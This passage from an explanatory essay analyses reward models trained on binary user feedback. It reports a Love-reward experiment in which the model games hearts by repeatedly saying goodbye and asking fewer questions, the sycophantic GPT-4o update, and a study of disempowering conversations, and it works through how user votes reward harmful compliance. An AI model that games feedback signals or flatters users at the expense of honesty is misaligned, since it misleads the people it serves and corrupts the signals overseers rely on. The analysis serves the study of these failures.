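Han and colleagues then combined three rewards, each with its own set of prompts. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried three weights for the Love reward. They tested each model with users on at least a million prompts.

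| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is about 280 more hearts per million responses. The smaller gain is statistically uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 19%. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The models also became more cheerful.

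The "bye" column shows reward hacking. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both models trained on the Love reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights, so the paper's introduction overstates the results when it claims the method maintains helpfulness and safety.

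The Love classifier also penalised valid refusals, because users seldom reward them. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward model to counter this bias. That model learned from preference pairs that expert annotators had judged for safety violations. Although the system was designed around binary user feedback, its safety signal came from the annotators' preference pairs.

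### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, meaning its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The answers endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update partly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The update added a reward based on these votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.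 In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, OpenAI had a small group of users try the model and looked at measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The results were good, but they would be expected to be good if training had increased the behaviour that earns thumbs-up votes, so this check could miss sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

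OpenAI did not publish the weight of the new reward or a version of the update without that reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the votes. Meta's experiment is clearer on this point because Meta changed only the weight of the user signal. Both companies rewarded what users like, and neither case shows that binary labels themselves cause sycophancy. Preference pairs judged by the same users could favour the same flattering responses.

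Newer evidence suggests that the problem affects more than one product. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on conversations with Claude that could disempower users, for instance by weakening their judgement. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, at least in the short term. The paper warns that a preference model trained on such feedback could learn to encourage disempowering behaviour.

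### When the user wanted the unsafe answer

Thumbs-down votes are a reasonable way to find some bad answers, such as insults or advice that the user recognises as wrong, but a poor way to find harmful compliance. If someone asks how to get onto a neighbour's wifi, the neighbour can't rate the answer, and the user is pleased with working instructions and annoyed by a refusal.

Suppose users rate 10,000 responses. Of these, 100 comply with harmful requests and 100 correctly refuse them. Suppose also that users approve of 90 of the harmful answers but only 20 of the refusals, and disapprove of a tenth of the other 9,800 responses. The votes then look like this:

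| Response | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 90 | 10 |
| Correct refusal | 20 | 80 |
| Everything else | 8,820 | 980 |

Only ten of the 100 harmful answers are among the 1,070 disapproved responses, where they make up less than 1%, and the other 90 are labeled desirable. Training on these votes would teach the model to comply with harmful requests. A class weight on disapproved responses would make this worse, because it would penalize 80 correct refusals more heavily but only ten harmful answers.

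More votes would not help either, because most users who make harmful requests err in the same direction, so their mistakes don't cancel as random ones tend to. KTO tends to ignore examples that fit badly, but this offers little protection here because most labels on these prompts are wrong, which makes the correct labels the ones that seem to fit badly.

A developer can still use the votes on ordinary prompts, where users know best whether an answer helped. On harmful prompts, the label has to come from someone who applies the safety rule instead of the user's wishes. The developer therefore has to find the harmful prompts first, including disguised ones, because any that the filter misses keep their inverted labels.
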